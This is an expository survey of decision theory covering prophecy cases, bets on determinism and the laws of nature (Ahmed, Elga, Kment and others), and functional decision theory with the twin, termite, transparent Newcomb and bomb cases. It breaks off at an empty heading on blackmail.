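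The agent who has heard the prophecy can escape in the same way. As they decide to take the $100 and reach for it, they should become more confident that they will succeed and less confident that the oracle was right. By the time they have the money, they should be nearly certain that the oracle was mistaken or that they misremembered the prophecy. An agent who takes the $1 and says "I knew I was going to" is wrongly treating their choice as inevitable because they knew it in advance.

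EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $100, provided that the agent leaves some room for the oracle to be wrong. Under both theories, taking the $100 is then worth $100 and taking the $1 is worth $1. An agent who is certain of the prophecy has zero credence that they will take the $100, so the news value of taking it is undefined. Hitchcock's rule also fails for this agent, because it requires first supposing that the agent takes the $100 and then applying evidence that they don't.

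Stern's rule has trouble even with a favourable prophecy. Suppose the oracle announces that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. Under his rule, the agent treats this gain as independent of the choice. If they suppose taking the $1, they still end up $100 richer, so the rule permits taking the $1. An agent who hears this prophecy will presumably take the $100, but Gallow thinks the rule is wrong to permit taking the $1, whether or not anyone does. Stern could reply that he never meant the rule for prophecies that reveal the choice. But this prophecy mentions only the agent's future wealth and reveals the choice indirectly, as many reports about the results of a choice will.

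Gallow says agents should stop relying on a prophecy if choosing rationally would be evidence against it. He says they can safely rely on it in his earlier cases, including the armour case. But if the oracle is right 98 per cent of the time, just deciding to go without armour should raise the pauper's credence that they will die from about 0.2 per cent to 15.5 per cent. So how far an agent can rely on an oracle depends partly on what they are about to do.

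## Choices fixed by the past and the laws of nature

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix what an agent will choose, so they match the choice as reliably as a perfect Predictor's prediction would. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction also determines how much money is in the boxes. Someone can make the agent's payoff depend on the past or the laws in a similar way by offering a bet on what they are like.

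Many philosophers think people can choose freely even if their choices are determined. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses the name soft determinism for the view that people act freely and that some truth about the distant past and some truth about the laws together determine what they do. Ahmed's only assumption about free choice is that decision theory should be able to advise anyone who makes one. Soft determinists can deliberate like anyone else, because they don't know which act the past has determined.

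### What would have been different

Under CDT, an agent considers what would happen if they acted differently, and determinism complicates this. Suppose someone keeps their hand down. Under determinism, exactly the same past and laws would always lead to the hand staying down, so if they had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different.

On Lewis's account, the nearest world where the hand goes up matches our history until a moment before, when a tiny "miracle" occurs, such as the firing of a neuron that did not fire in our world. This event breaks our laws, so that world has slightly different ones. On the philosopher Cian Dorr's account, which McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the nearest world obeys our laws throughout and matches our history on the large scale, but differs from it microscopically all the way back.

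Dorr imagines Frank, who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. That sounds absurd, but it also sounds odd to say that the glass would have required a different early universe.

In most decisions it doesn't matter which account is right. Neither a misfiring neuron nor a few displaced atoms would change the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, so CDT recommends two-boxing on either account. The difference matters when the payoffs depend on the laws themselves or on the exact state of the past.

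### A bet on the remote past

In Ahmed's first case, Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket. The claim written on it is that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. Suzie must bet that this claim is true, but she chooses the terms by raising or lowering her hand. She risks $1 to win $10 if she raises it, and $10 to win $1 if she lowers it.

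| | Slip true | Slip false |
|--|--|--|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism. If she lowers her hand, the past determined that she would, so the slip is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, the slip is false and she loses $1. She knows that nobody will ever win or lose the $10. Lowering her hand has a news value of $1 and raising it −$1, so EDT gives the obvious advice to lower it.

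CDT doesn't. Let c be Suzie's credence that the slip is true. Nothing she does now can affect the world of 10 million BC, so

U(raising) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(lowering) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Raising her hand comes out $9 ahead whatever c is. A bookmaker could keep repeating the offer and take a dollar from her each time, and she would know this in advance.

Ahmed argues that CDT in its usual form doesn't let a causalist cross out the two outcomes that can't happen. If Suzie has credence 0.5 that the slip is true, and the slip concerns something her act can't affect, she must also have credence 0.5 that it would be true if she raised her hand. CDT therefore gives the $10 a weight of 0.5, although she is certain she won't get it.

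Another response uses Price's account of causation, on which a correlation that survives free choice counts as causal. Suzie's act would then influence the state of the world in 10 million BC, so according to CDT she should lower her hand. Ahmed objects that, under determinism, every human act would then cause all the past events that determined it. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all, but allows that a reader who accepts the theory can instead conclude from his argument that everything we do influences the distant past.

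The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible Predictor, so a causalist could accept the loss. Ahmed thinks this is harder in Suzie's case. Many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the Predictor couldn't be wrong, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, would lower their hand. Soft determinism is also a common position, whereas few people believe they have met an infallible Predictor. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares raising the hand to betting that one is not taking that very bet. This resemblance probably explains why causalists who happily two-box find Suzie's case uncomfortable.

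Ahmed also does not think causalists can escape by giving up soft determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy, and the slip describes a past state that matches Suzie's act only 80 per cent of the time. Raising her hand pays $3 if the slip is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering it pays $1 or loses $3. CDT recommends raising, which is $2 better whether or not the slip is true, although the news value is −$0.20 for raising and $0.20 for lowering. This version is much less embarrassing for the causalist than the original case, which is striking because the loss is certain. The new version is just a Newcomb problem with an 80 per cent accurate Predictor.

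### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other bet concerns only the laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) presents it as the story of a scientist finishing a paper about a deterministic theory, D, for which the evidence is excellent. The scientist has only the conclusion left to write, and cares about nothing except getting it right.

| | D true | D false |
|--|--|--|
| Endorse D | 1 | 0 |
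| Deny D | 0 | 1 |

Obviously the scientist should endorse D. But suppose we calculate the causal utilities using Lewis's account, on which a different choice would have required a small miracle. Suppose also that the scientist has credence 0.9 in D and, if D is true, is equally likely to endorse or deny it. If D is false, assume it would be false whatever the scientist wrote.

| How things are | Credence | If the scientist endorsed D | If the scientist denied D |
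|--|--|--|--|
| D true, scientist endorses it | 0.45 | Right | Right, because D would be false |
| D true, scientist denies it | 0.45 | Wrong, because D would be false | Wrong |
| D false | 0.10 | Wrong | Right |

Endorsing D has a causal utility of 0.45, and denying it has a causal utility of 0.55. The difference of 0.1 equals the scientist's credence that D is false, and it stays the same however the other 0.9 is divided between the top two rows. CDT therefore recommends denying D even if the scientist becomes more confident of endorsing it. Even if better evidence raised the scientist's credence in D to 0.99, CDT would still recommend denying it, by a margin of 0.01.

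Dorr's account avoids both problems. On his account, D would be true whatever the scientist wrote, so CDT recommends endorsing D. If Suzie acted differently, the distant past would have been different too, so CDT recommends that she lower her hand.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of supposition can give the right advice about the laws and still recommend the dominant act whenever the payoffs depend on the past, as causalists might hope. The proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. A supposition here is any procedure that turns the agent's credences into new ones in which the act is certain. EDT uses conditional probability, and CDT uses subjunctive supposition.

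Let D again be a deterministic theory in which the agent has credence above one half. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was one that, if D is true, leads to the agent raising their hand now. The agent can raise their hand or not, and is certain that they have no influence over D or H.

In Problem 1, raising the hand endorses D and not raising it denies D. The agent gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. In Problem 2, the agent has the same credences but wants different things. They get M if H is true, and a smaller amount T for not raising their hand. Problem 2 is Newcomb's problem if H is the proposition that the opaque box is full, M is a million, T is a thousand, and raising the hand is one-boxing.

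| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Problem 1: raise | 1 | 0 | impossible | 0 |
| Problem 1: don't raise | impossible | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Problem 2: raise | M | M | impossible | 0 |
| Problem 2: don't raise | impossible | M + T | T | T |

If D is true, the meaning of H rules out two combinations: the hand going up when H is false, and the hand staying down when H is true. For the hand to go up, the world in 1900 must have been in a state that led to this, which makes H true.

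Now write letters for the agent's credences on each supposition:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Supposing the agent raises their hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing the agent doesn't | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1, and no entry is negative. The zeros appear because supposing an act makes it certain, so anything incompatible with it gets zero credence. The proof has three steps.

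1. In Problem 1 the agent should endorse D. The value of endorsing it is a, and the value of denying it is d + f. So d + f < a.
2. In Problem 2 the agent should keep their hand down. So M(a + b) < (M + T)d + Te + Tf. Because d + e + f = 1, the right-hand side equals Md + T, and therefore a + b − d < T/M. The dominance argument applies however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d can't be positive. Hence a ≤ d − b.
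3. Putting these together, d + f < d − b, so b + f < 0. But neither b nor f can be negative, which is a contradiction.

So no theory of this kind can tell the agent both to bet on a well-supported deterministic theory in Problem 1 and to "two-box" in Problem 2. Someone who wants both verdicts has to value acts in some other way. Elga, a causalist, finds all three commitments attractive but doesn't say which to give up.

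A related calculation of Elga's shows where the conflict comes from. Causalists usually tell agents to keep the same credence in anything they can't influence, whichever act they suppose they perform. Suppose the agent's credence in D is 0.9, both on the supposition that the hand goes up and on the supposition that it stays down. If the hand goes up, H is true whenever D is, so the agent's credence in H must be at least 0.9. If the hand stays down, H is false whenever D is true, so the credence in H can be at most 0.1. The agent therefore can't keep the same credence in H on both suppositions, and could keep both credences fixed only if the credence in D were one half or less.

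### Letting the past differ

A causalist who follows Dorr gives up the two-boxing verdict in Problem 2, because on Dorr's view, if the hand had stayed down, the world in 1900 would have been microscopically different and H would have been false. In defence of this view, Elga suggests that any oddness is tolerable because hardly anyone cares about the exact state of the world in 1900. The view doesn't affect the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the money is large enough to see. But it seems to imply that the player in Schmidt's story should leave the £1,000, because the dwarfs' cheque is one of the microscopic things that would have been different.

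If the laws are held fixed, the scientist's problem also arises for claims about the past instead of claims about the laws. Williamson and Sandgren imagine another scientist, who is convinced of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain precise state. If the scientist affirms that the universe was in that state, and it was, their answer is correct. But on Dorr's account, if they had denied it, the universe would never have been in that state, so the denial would have been correct too. The calculation is the same as before, and CDT permits the scientist to deny a claim they are nearly certain is true.

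Kment gets a similar result by rewriting Suzie's slip. The claim on the new slip is that a specific state, the one the world was actually in yesterday, combines with the laws to determine that she lowers her hand. On Dorr's account the laws would be the same whatever Suzie did, so the claim would have the same truth value whether she raised or lowered her hand. Raising her hand is again $9 better in both columns and certain to lose a dollar.

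Dorr cares more about the laws than about the exact past because people devote their lives to discovering the laws, but not to discovering the position of every atom. That may be a good guide to how people use the word "if", but someone who has bet money on the position of an atom needs more reason than that to care more about the laws.

A causalist could also give up the verdict in Problem 1. Elga reports that the philosopher Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that agents influence the laws, on the view that laws merely summarise what happens. A causalist who accepted this idea would no longer have to treat D as beyond the scientist's control. But they would have to explain why this influence should ever lead someone to deny a theory they have every reason to believe.

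### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren want to hold both the past and the laws fixed. One way is to admit impossible worlds, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. In such a world the past and the laws determine that the scientist endorses D, but the scientist denies it anyway. If worlds like this can be the nearest ones, D stays true whatever the scientist does. The causal utility of endorsing D then equals the credence in D, which is 0.9 in the example, and the causal utility of denying it is 0.1. Elga's proof no longer applies, because the entries that had to be zero can now be positive.

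Allowing contradictions makes the logic less orderly, and the nearest world in which the scientist denies D might also be one in which they endorse it. Williamson and Sandgren rule this out by requiring the nearest worlds to contain as few impossibilities as they can. Schwarz had suggested something similar in a 2014 blog post, "Decision-making under determinism", but was uneasy about it because he wondered how an agent could assign a value to a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren reply that we can value an impossible world by the outcomes that hold in it. This works for a scientist who cares only about being right, but it is less clear what to do when an agent cares about several things that can't all hold together.

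Their alternative reinterprets the bet and needs only possible worlds. When scientists debate the laws, they care about the laws of this world, not the laws of the world that would have existed if they had written a different conclusion. So they take the bet to be on the claim that this world, the actual one, obeys D. If the scientist had chosen differently, a small miracle would have occurred and D would have been false in the resulting world. But it would still have been true that this world obeys D, because "this world" still refers to the actual one. Philosophers call an expression that keeps the same referent across possible worlds a rigid designator.

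If someone insists on betting on D in the original sense, Williamson and Sandgren answer that the scientist faces no coherent decision, because the choice would affect which dependency hypothesis is true. Rigid designators also allow some strange bets. In one of their examples, a bet pays $100 if the agent doesn't actually take it and costs $10 if they do, so nobody who takes it can win. Standard CDT values the bet at 100(1 − b) − 10b dollars, where b is the agent's credence that they will take it. It therefore recommends the bet to anyone who is less than about 91 per cent sure of taking it.

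Suzie's slip already refers to the actual laws, so neither repair helps her. For cases like hers, Williamson and Sandgren rely on their earlier proposal in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) that an agent should give no weight to an outcome they know would break the laws, and should rescale their credences in the rest. Raising her hand can then only lose her $1, and lowering it can only gain her $1. This theory, which they call Selective Causal Decision Theory, still recommends two-boxing in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent doesn't know which outcomes the laws rule out.

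The advice is less clear if Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that the laws rule those outcomes out. If the exclusion requires certainty, she should raise her hand, because every outcome counts again and raising is $9 better in each column. She then loses 89 cents on average. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and any figure looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson also consider a third option, making the exclusion depend on what the agent knows, but don't choose among the three. Under any of them, a small change in Suzie's beliefs can reverse the advice.

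### Whether Suzie has a decision to make

Sobel and Joyce defend CDT by denying that agents like Suzie face a decision in the relevant sense. If the slip is true, she can't raise her hand without breaking a law of nature, and if it is false, she can't lower it. Joyce says that someone who frames a problem so that each state entails one act is "engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". They can find out what they will do, but the dominance argument can't help them choose. Joyce doesn't think determinism prevents ordinary decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain and no rain as the states, since each is compatible with either act.

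Sandgren and Williamson object that people in these cases can still choose well or badly. They describe a choice among three acts, in which each possible state of the world rules out exactly one act.

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Act A never pays anything, because it would pay 100 only in the state that makes it impossible. B and C always pay 10. Two acts are possible in every state, so even by Joyce's standard the agent seems to have a choice, and choosing A would clearly be a mistake. Yet CDT recommends A if the agent is confident enough that State 1 holds. A defender of CDT could avoid that recommendation by saying that the agent has no decision to make, but the agent would then get no advice in a case where good advice is easy to give.

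### When to reason like an evidentialist

Kment thinks the mistake lies in asking what each act would cause. Agents should instead ask how well an act turns out in worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision doesn't affect. These facts include the laws and, if there is no backward causation, the entire past. The agent doesn't know all of them, so she has to average over the possibilities. Kment also has her assume, when evaluating an act, that the unaffected facts permit it. Suzie can raise her hand only if the past leads to her raising it, and in every such case the slip is false. Raising is therefore worth −$1 and lowering $1.

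This makes the theory a mixture of EDT and CDT. Let Det be the hypothesis that the unaffected facts determine what the agent does. Kment proves that the value of an act A is

w × V(A, given Det) + (1 − w) × U(A, given not-Det)

where w is the agent's credence in Det on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit A. Someone who is certain of determinism should reason like an evidentialist, and someone who is certain that the past leaves their choice open should reason like a causalist.

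Kment therefore accepts one-boxing when the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct forecast. But the formula also favours one-boxing at much lower credences. Suppose the Predictor is 99 per cent accurate and the agent considers both acts equally likely. The calculation is then the same as for a small credence in backward causation, and one-boxing is better once w exceeds 1/980, which requires a credence in determinism of only about 0.002. Hardly anyone has grounds to be that sure that determinism is false, so in practice this is a one-boxing theory. The theory also implies that a convinced determinist in the smoking case who can't tell whether they feel the urge should not smoke, because abstaining has the higher news value.

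The theory doesn't always tell people to endorse a deterministic theory they believe, either. In another of Kment's cases, the agent has credence 0.6 that D is true and determines that they will deny it, 0.1 that D is true and determines that they will assert it, and 0.3 that D is false and the laws are chancy, so their credence in D is 0.7. Only the second and third possibilities permit asserting D, so asserting it is worth 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. Only the first and third permit denying it, so denying it is worth 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. Kment accepts that the agent should deny D and finds this plausible on reflection, but many people will think the agent should say what they believe.

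### One way of supposing, or several

According to McNamara, how we should suppose an act depends on context, because what we hold fixed when we say "if" varies between conversations. A speaker might say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the speaker has in mind the weapons of the Korean War or those of Caesar's own time. McNamara suggests that each context makes some question salient, and that we hold its answer fixed as long as the act doesn't causally affect it. In Newcomb's problem, the salient question is how much money is in the opaque box. In the scientist's case, it is whether D is true, so we hold that fixed and CDT recommends endorsing D.

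Elga mentions this kind of approach as worth exploring, and it avoids the proof by using different suppositions in the two problems. The difficulty is to say which supposition belongs to which decision. Suzie's bet shows how hard this can be. Suppose her slip describes only a past state, and that she is nearly certain of D, which combines with that state to determine that she lowers her hand, and with any other to determine that she raises it. One salient question is whether the slip is true, and holding the answer fixed gives the original table, in which raising is always better. McNamara points out that another way of dividing up the possibilities fits the story equally well:

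| | D true | D false, slip true | D false, slip false |
|--|--|--|--|
| Raise hand | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

Lowering pays $2 more in the first column and $9 less in each of the others, so CDT now recommends lowering if Suzie's credence in D is above 9/11, or about 0.82. McNamara adds rules for contexts with competing questions, because he is sure that raising is self-defeating. The context may explain this judgement, or the judgement may be what makes one question seem more natural than the other. Elga also asks what such a theory would recommend in a choice that combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

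Fusco challenges a different assumption of the proof, that the agent evaluates both problems with the same credences. If deliberation can change what an agent expects to do, as in Death in Damascus, the agent may start both problems with the same credences but have different ones by the time they act.

Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A Predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was Hoboken, or $15 in Secaucus if it was Secaucus. If she starts out 75 per cent sure of staying and trusts the forecast completely, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so she becomes surer of staying. In a second case, a different Predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the forecast was Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever the forecast. Going always leaves her $5 better off, so she chooses to go and becomes surer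 that she will. The same starting credences can therefore lead to both choices, even though no single set of credences at the moment of acting would support both.

Fusco adds up the payoffs for an agent who faces both of Elga's problems at once. The combined problem is a Newcomb problem only if the small guaranteed prize is worth more than the prize for being right about D, so a causalist has no general duty to keep their hand down.

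The example is sound, but its lesson is harder to apply to Elga's problems. If supposing a different act always keeps the past fixed, denying D is at least as good as endorsing it in Problem 1, however sure the agent is of endorsing it, as the scientist's figures showed. If supposing a different act always keeps the laws fixed, raising the hand is better in Problem 2 whenever M is large enough compared with T, whatever the agent expects to do. To get both verdicts, Fusco needs a way of supposing that keeps the past fixed in some cases and the laws in others. She leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that her account of deliberation doesn't depend on the answer. That may be true in Hoboken, where the payoffs depend only on an ordinary forecast, but in Elga's problems the payoffs depend on the laws and the exact past.

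### Which histories to compare

Ahmed thinks these repairs are unnecessary because CDT compares the wrong things. He imagines someone about to bet on a clay-court tennis match between Federer and Nadal. An oracle says that Federer will win 95 per cent of their future matches, and that Nadal will win all of those on clay. It would be foolish to bet on Federer because of the first prediction when the second is more relevant. Ahmed thinks CDT makes a similar mistake by judging Suzie's options by how they turn out across a range of nearby worlds instead of how they turn out in the actual world.

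Suzie doesn't know which world is actual, but she knows that it contains no miracles. On Ahmed's view, she should in effect compare two whole histories, one in which the state of the world in 10 million BC leads to her raising her hand and losing a dollar, and one in which it leads to her lowering her hand and winning a dollar. Under CDT, she instead compares two ways of continuing the same past, although she is certain that the laws allow only one.

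A causalist can agree with everything Ahmed says about tennis, because someone who bets on Nadal is only predicting the match. Suzie is also deciding what to do, and the causalist thinks that deciding requires her to consider continuations that won't happen. If she instead compares whole histories, she should do the same when she faces Newcomb's boxes, and in most of the histories where she takes one box, the Predictor has filled it.

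## Choosing the procedure that the predictor reads

When causalists consider acting differently, they hold the Predictor's forecast fixed. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) consider this a mistake if the forecast came from an accurate model of the agent. The agent and the model then follow the same procedure, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one, still working properly, giving a different answer while the other's stayed the same.

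Agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) choose as if they were fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. They expect their choice to determine the forecast, but they do not believe that any influence travels back in time.

### Two copies in separate rooms

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. The agent's winnings are:

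| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|--|--|--|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast, as Lewis pointed out in 1979. *One David Lewis defects on another*, by the Less Wrong user transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), retells his version with two identical robots. Each robot faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box that holds $1 million only if the other robot leaves its own $1,000 behind.

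Lewis thought each should defect. Neither can influence the other, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. If the agent is 99 per cent sure her twin will defect, the causal utility is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. Two copies who both reason this way get $1,000 each.

But if the copies are deterministic and receive identical inputs, they can't choose differently. The agent knows that she will never receive $0 or $1,001,000, and that if she cooperates she will get a million, so $10,000 seems a strange value to put on cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares have her ask how the reasoning she shares with her twin should end. Both get a million if it ends in cooperating and a thousand if it ends in defecting.

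Lewis's explanation of one-boxers' wealth, that they are rewarded for irrationality, is harder to apply here because nobody in this story is giving out such rewards. A causalist can still say that cooperators are lucky that their twins cooperate too, and that either of them would have made another $1,000 by defecting alone. Transhumanist_atom_understander would tell a defecting robot that if it had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too. A robot modelled on Lewis would answer that the other would have defected anyway. No observation can settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about everything that actually happened. Lewis evaluates such sentences by supposing that a tiny miracle in one robot's circuits changes that robot's choice but not the other's, so his verdict about the copies follows from his view of what "if" means.

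### From timeless to functional decision theory

Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking case, where most of them agree that the dominant act is right. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, finds a difference that causalists already recognise. A causalist would gladly resolve to one-box before the Predictor's examination but would see no point in resolving not to smoke, because no resolution can change her genes.

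Yudkowsky concludes that the Predictor responds to the result of the agent's deliberation but the gene doesn't. His timeless decision theory adds a new kind of node to the causal graph that represents the output of an abstract computation. Arrows lead from this node to every physical process that carries out the computation, and the agent chooses as if she were setting the node's value. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, FDT is a successor to this theory and a generalisation of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent picks the best overall plan for responding to possible observations and follows it whatever she observes.

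Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between a computation and whatever would be different if its output were different. Correlation alone isn't enough. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

Their formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

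The symbols mean the following:

- P is the agent's credences, and x is what the agent has observed.
- G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the outputs of computations.
- a ranges over the available acts, and "argmax" picks the act for which the expression after it is largest.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- do(...) is an intervention on one variable, which changes only what depends on that variable according to G.
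- The quotation marks, which replace underlining in the original, show that the agent is setting a variable in her model. The variable stands for the output of FDT when someone runs it on P, G and x.

In the same notation, CDT maximises E(V | do(act = a), x). It sets the physical act, whereas FDT sets the output of the procedure. CDT also updates the agent's credences on x, which FDT uses only to identify which output to set.

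In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate Predictor, setting the procedure's output to "one-box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "two-box" makes it 0.01. Each act therefore has the same value as under EDT, and FDT recommends one-boxing. An agent who reasons this way should be nearly certain that the box is full, and might wonder whether to take both boxes after all. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that supposing she takes both means supposing that her procedure outputs "two-box", in which case the box is probably empty.

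In the smoking case, the gene doesn't depend on the procedure's output. The probability of cancer is therefore the same whichever output the agent supposes, and FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares use a more complicated model, in which the gene changes the agent's desires and she can't tell which desires she has. The output she is setting then controls her act only if she has the gene. Smoking is still better, by her credence that she has the gene multiplied by the value of smoking. They recommend abandoning the example anyway, because nobody would smoke in a population that followed EDT, so the correlation that leads evidentialists to avoid smoking wouldn't exist.

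### A letter about termites

They prefer a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, in which self-knowledge doesn't help the evidentialist. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether this is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two situations: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

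Given the letter, paying proves that the house is sound. Under EDT, she therefore compares losing $1,000 if she pays with losing $1,000,000 if she refuses, and she should pay. Under FDT, she compares two procedures. Let t be her credence in termites before the letter arrives.

value of paying = −t × $1,000,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000

value of refusing = −t × $1,000,000

Refusing is better by (1 − t) × $1,000. Her procedure affects when she gets letters but not whether she has termites. CDT also recommends refusing, because her choice can't change whether the termites are there.

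In Death in Damascus, by contrast, FDT gives the same answer as EDT. The agent supposes that Death's appointment book changes with her decision, so she stays in the more comfortable city, and she would pay for Ahmed's coin toss.

Whether FDT recommends one-boxing depends on how the Predictor works. Neal's statistical Predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning. Its forecast for a participant would be the same even if her procedure gave a different output, unless many people in the sample it learned from also used her procedure. Without that link, this Predictor is like the gene, and FDT recommends taking both boxes.

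An agent may not know whether the Predictor models her reasoning. If it is right 99 per cent of the time either way, one-boxing is better under FDT once her credence that it does exceeds 1/980, the same threshold as for backward causation. It is harder to say what counts as modelling. A Predictor who reads eye movements picks up signs of how somebody reasons without going through the reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares's examples don't settle whether that counts.

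### A million in plain view

FDT disagrees with the two older theories, CDT and EDT, when the agent can see what is in both boxes. In this version, which comes from Gary Drescher, the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees the million. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT recommend taking both.

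FDT doesn't update on the sight of the million. The agent sets the output that her procedure gives when the box is full, and that output helps determine whether she ever sees a full box. Suppose that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, and that the Predictor is 99 per cent accurate. Then

value of one-boxing when full = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

value of two-boxing when full = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

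So FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 on the table, though the agent can see that taking it would cost her nothing.

Many people find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case from Derek Parfit that has the same structure but provokes the opposite reaction. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she will pay. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A traveller who would pay loses an average of $10,990, counting the times the driver misjudges her, while one who wouldn't pay loses an average of $990,000.

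Once the traveller reaches the city, they are already safe, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. A driver who can foresee this will leave followers of either theory in the desert. FDT recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the two stories differently because one involves visible cash and the desert story involves a rescuer whom it would be wrong to cheat. If the wrongness of cheating explains people's judgements, the desert case supports FDT less than it appears to, because a traveller who cares about keeping promises has a reason to pay under any theory.

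They also point out that followers of all three theories would bind themselves to one-box if they could do so before the forecast. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act as though one had, without having to arrange the commitment. Unlike an evidentialist, an FDT agent has no reason to pay to keep the box closed, because looking inside never leads her to a choice she would have wanted to prevent.

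A causalist will deny that a reason to bind yourself to one-boxing is also a reason to one-box when you aren't bound, because only the binding helps to put the million in the box. She can wish she were bound to one-box and still have no reason to do it unbound.

### The bomb in the left box

The philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of FDT, devised a case in which acting as though one were bound is fatal. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free but contains a visible live bomb that will kill anyone who takes it. A Predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that the agent would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left one. If it had forecast that the agent would take the left box, there would be no bomb. The Predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts, and nobody will ever predict the agent's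 behaviour again.

CDT and EDT take the bomb as given and recommend paying the $100. Under FDT, the agent again compares outputs:

| Output on seeing a bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong |
|--|--|--|
| Go left | No bomb, and the left box is free | Bomb, and the agent dies |
| Go right | Bomb, and the agent pays $100 | No bomb, and the left box is free |

Let e be the Predictor's error rate and L the value of the agent's life in dollars. "Go left" is worth −e × L, and "go right" is worth −(1 − e) × $100. With e at one in a trillion trillion, going left is better unless L is more than about $100 trillion trillion. FDT therefore recommends that the agent take the box with the bomb and save $100, even though they know it will kill them.

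Defenders of FDT accept the verdict and say that the story is misleading because it starts from the freak event. They argue that a decision procedure should be judged by the probabilities that define the whole problem. If a trillion trillion agents faced this Predictor and were all disposed to go left, about one would die and the others would each save $100. Some compare the case to a lottery with terrible odds, which is still a bad investment even if the story stipulates that this ticket wins.

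The comparison is unfair in one respect, because someone buying a lottery ticket doesn't know whether it will win, while the agent knows about the bomb. If the buyer reliably knew that this ticket would win, buying it would be sensible however bad the lottery was in general. Defenders have to say that the agent should set such information aside when the Predictor's behaviour depended on how the agent would respond to it. That position is consistent, and by the same reasoning an agent who can see the million leaves the $1,000 beside it. But in the bomb case the agent loses everything by following this reasoning, and nobody who exists benefits.

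### Blackmail, parents and policies

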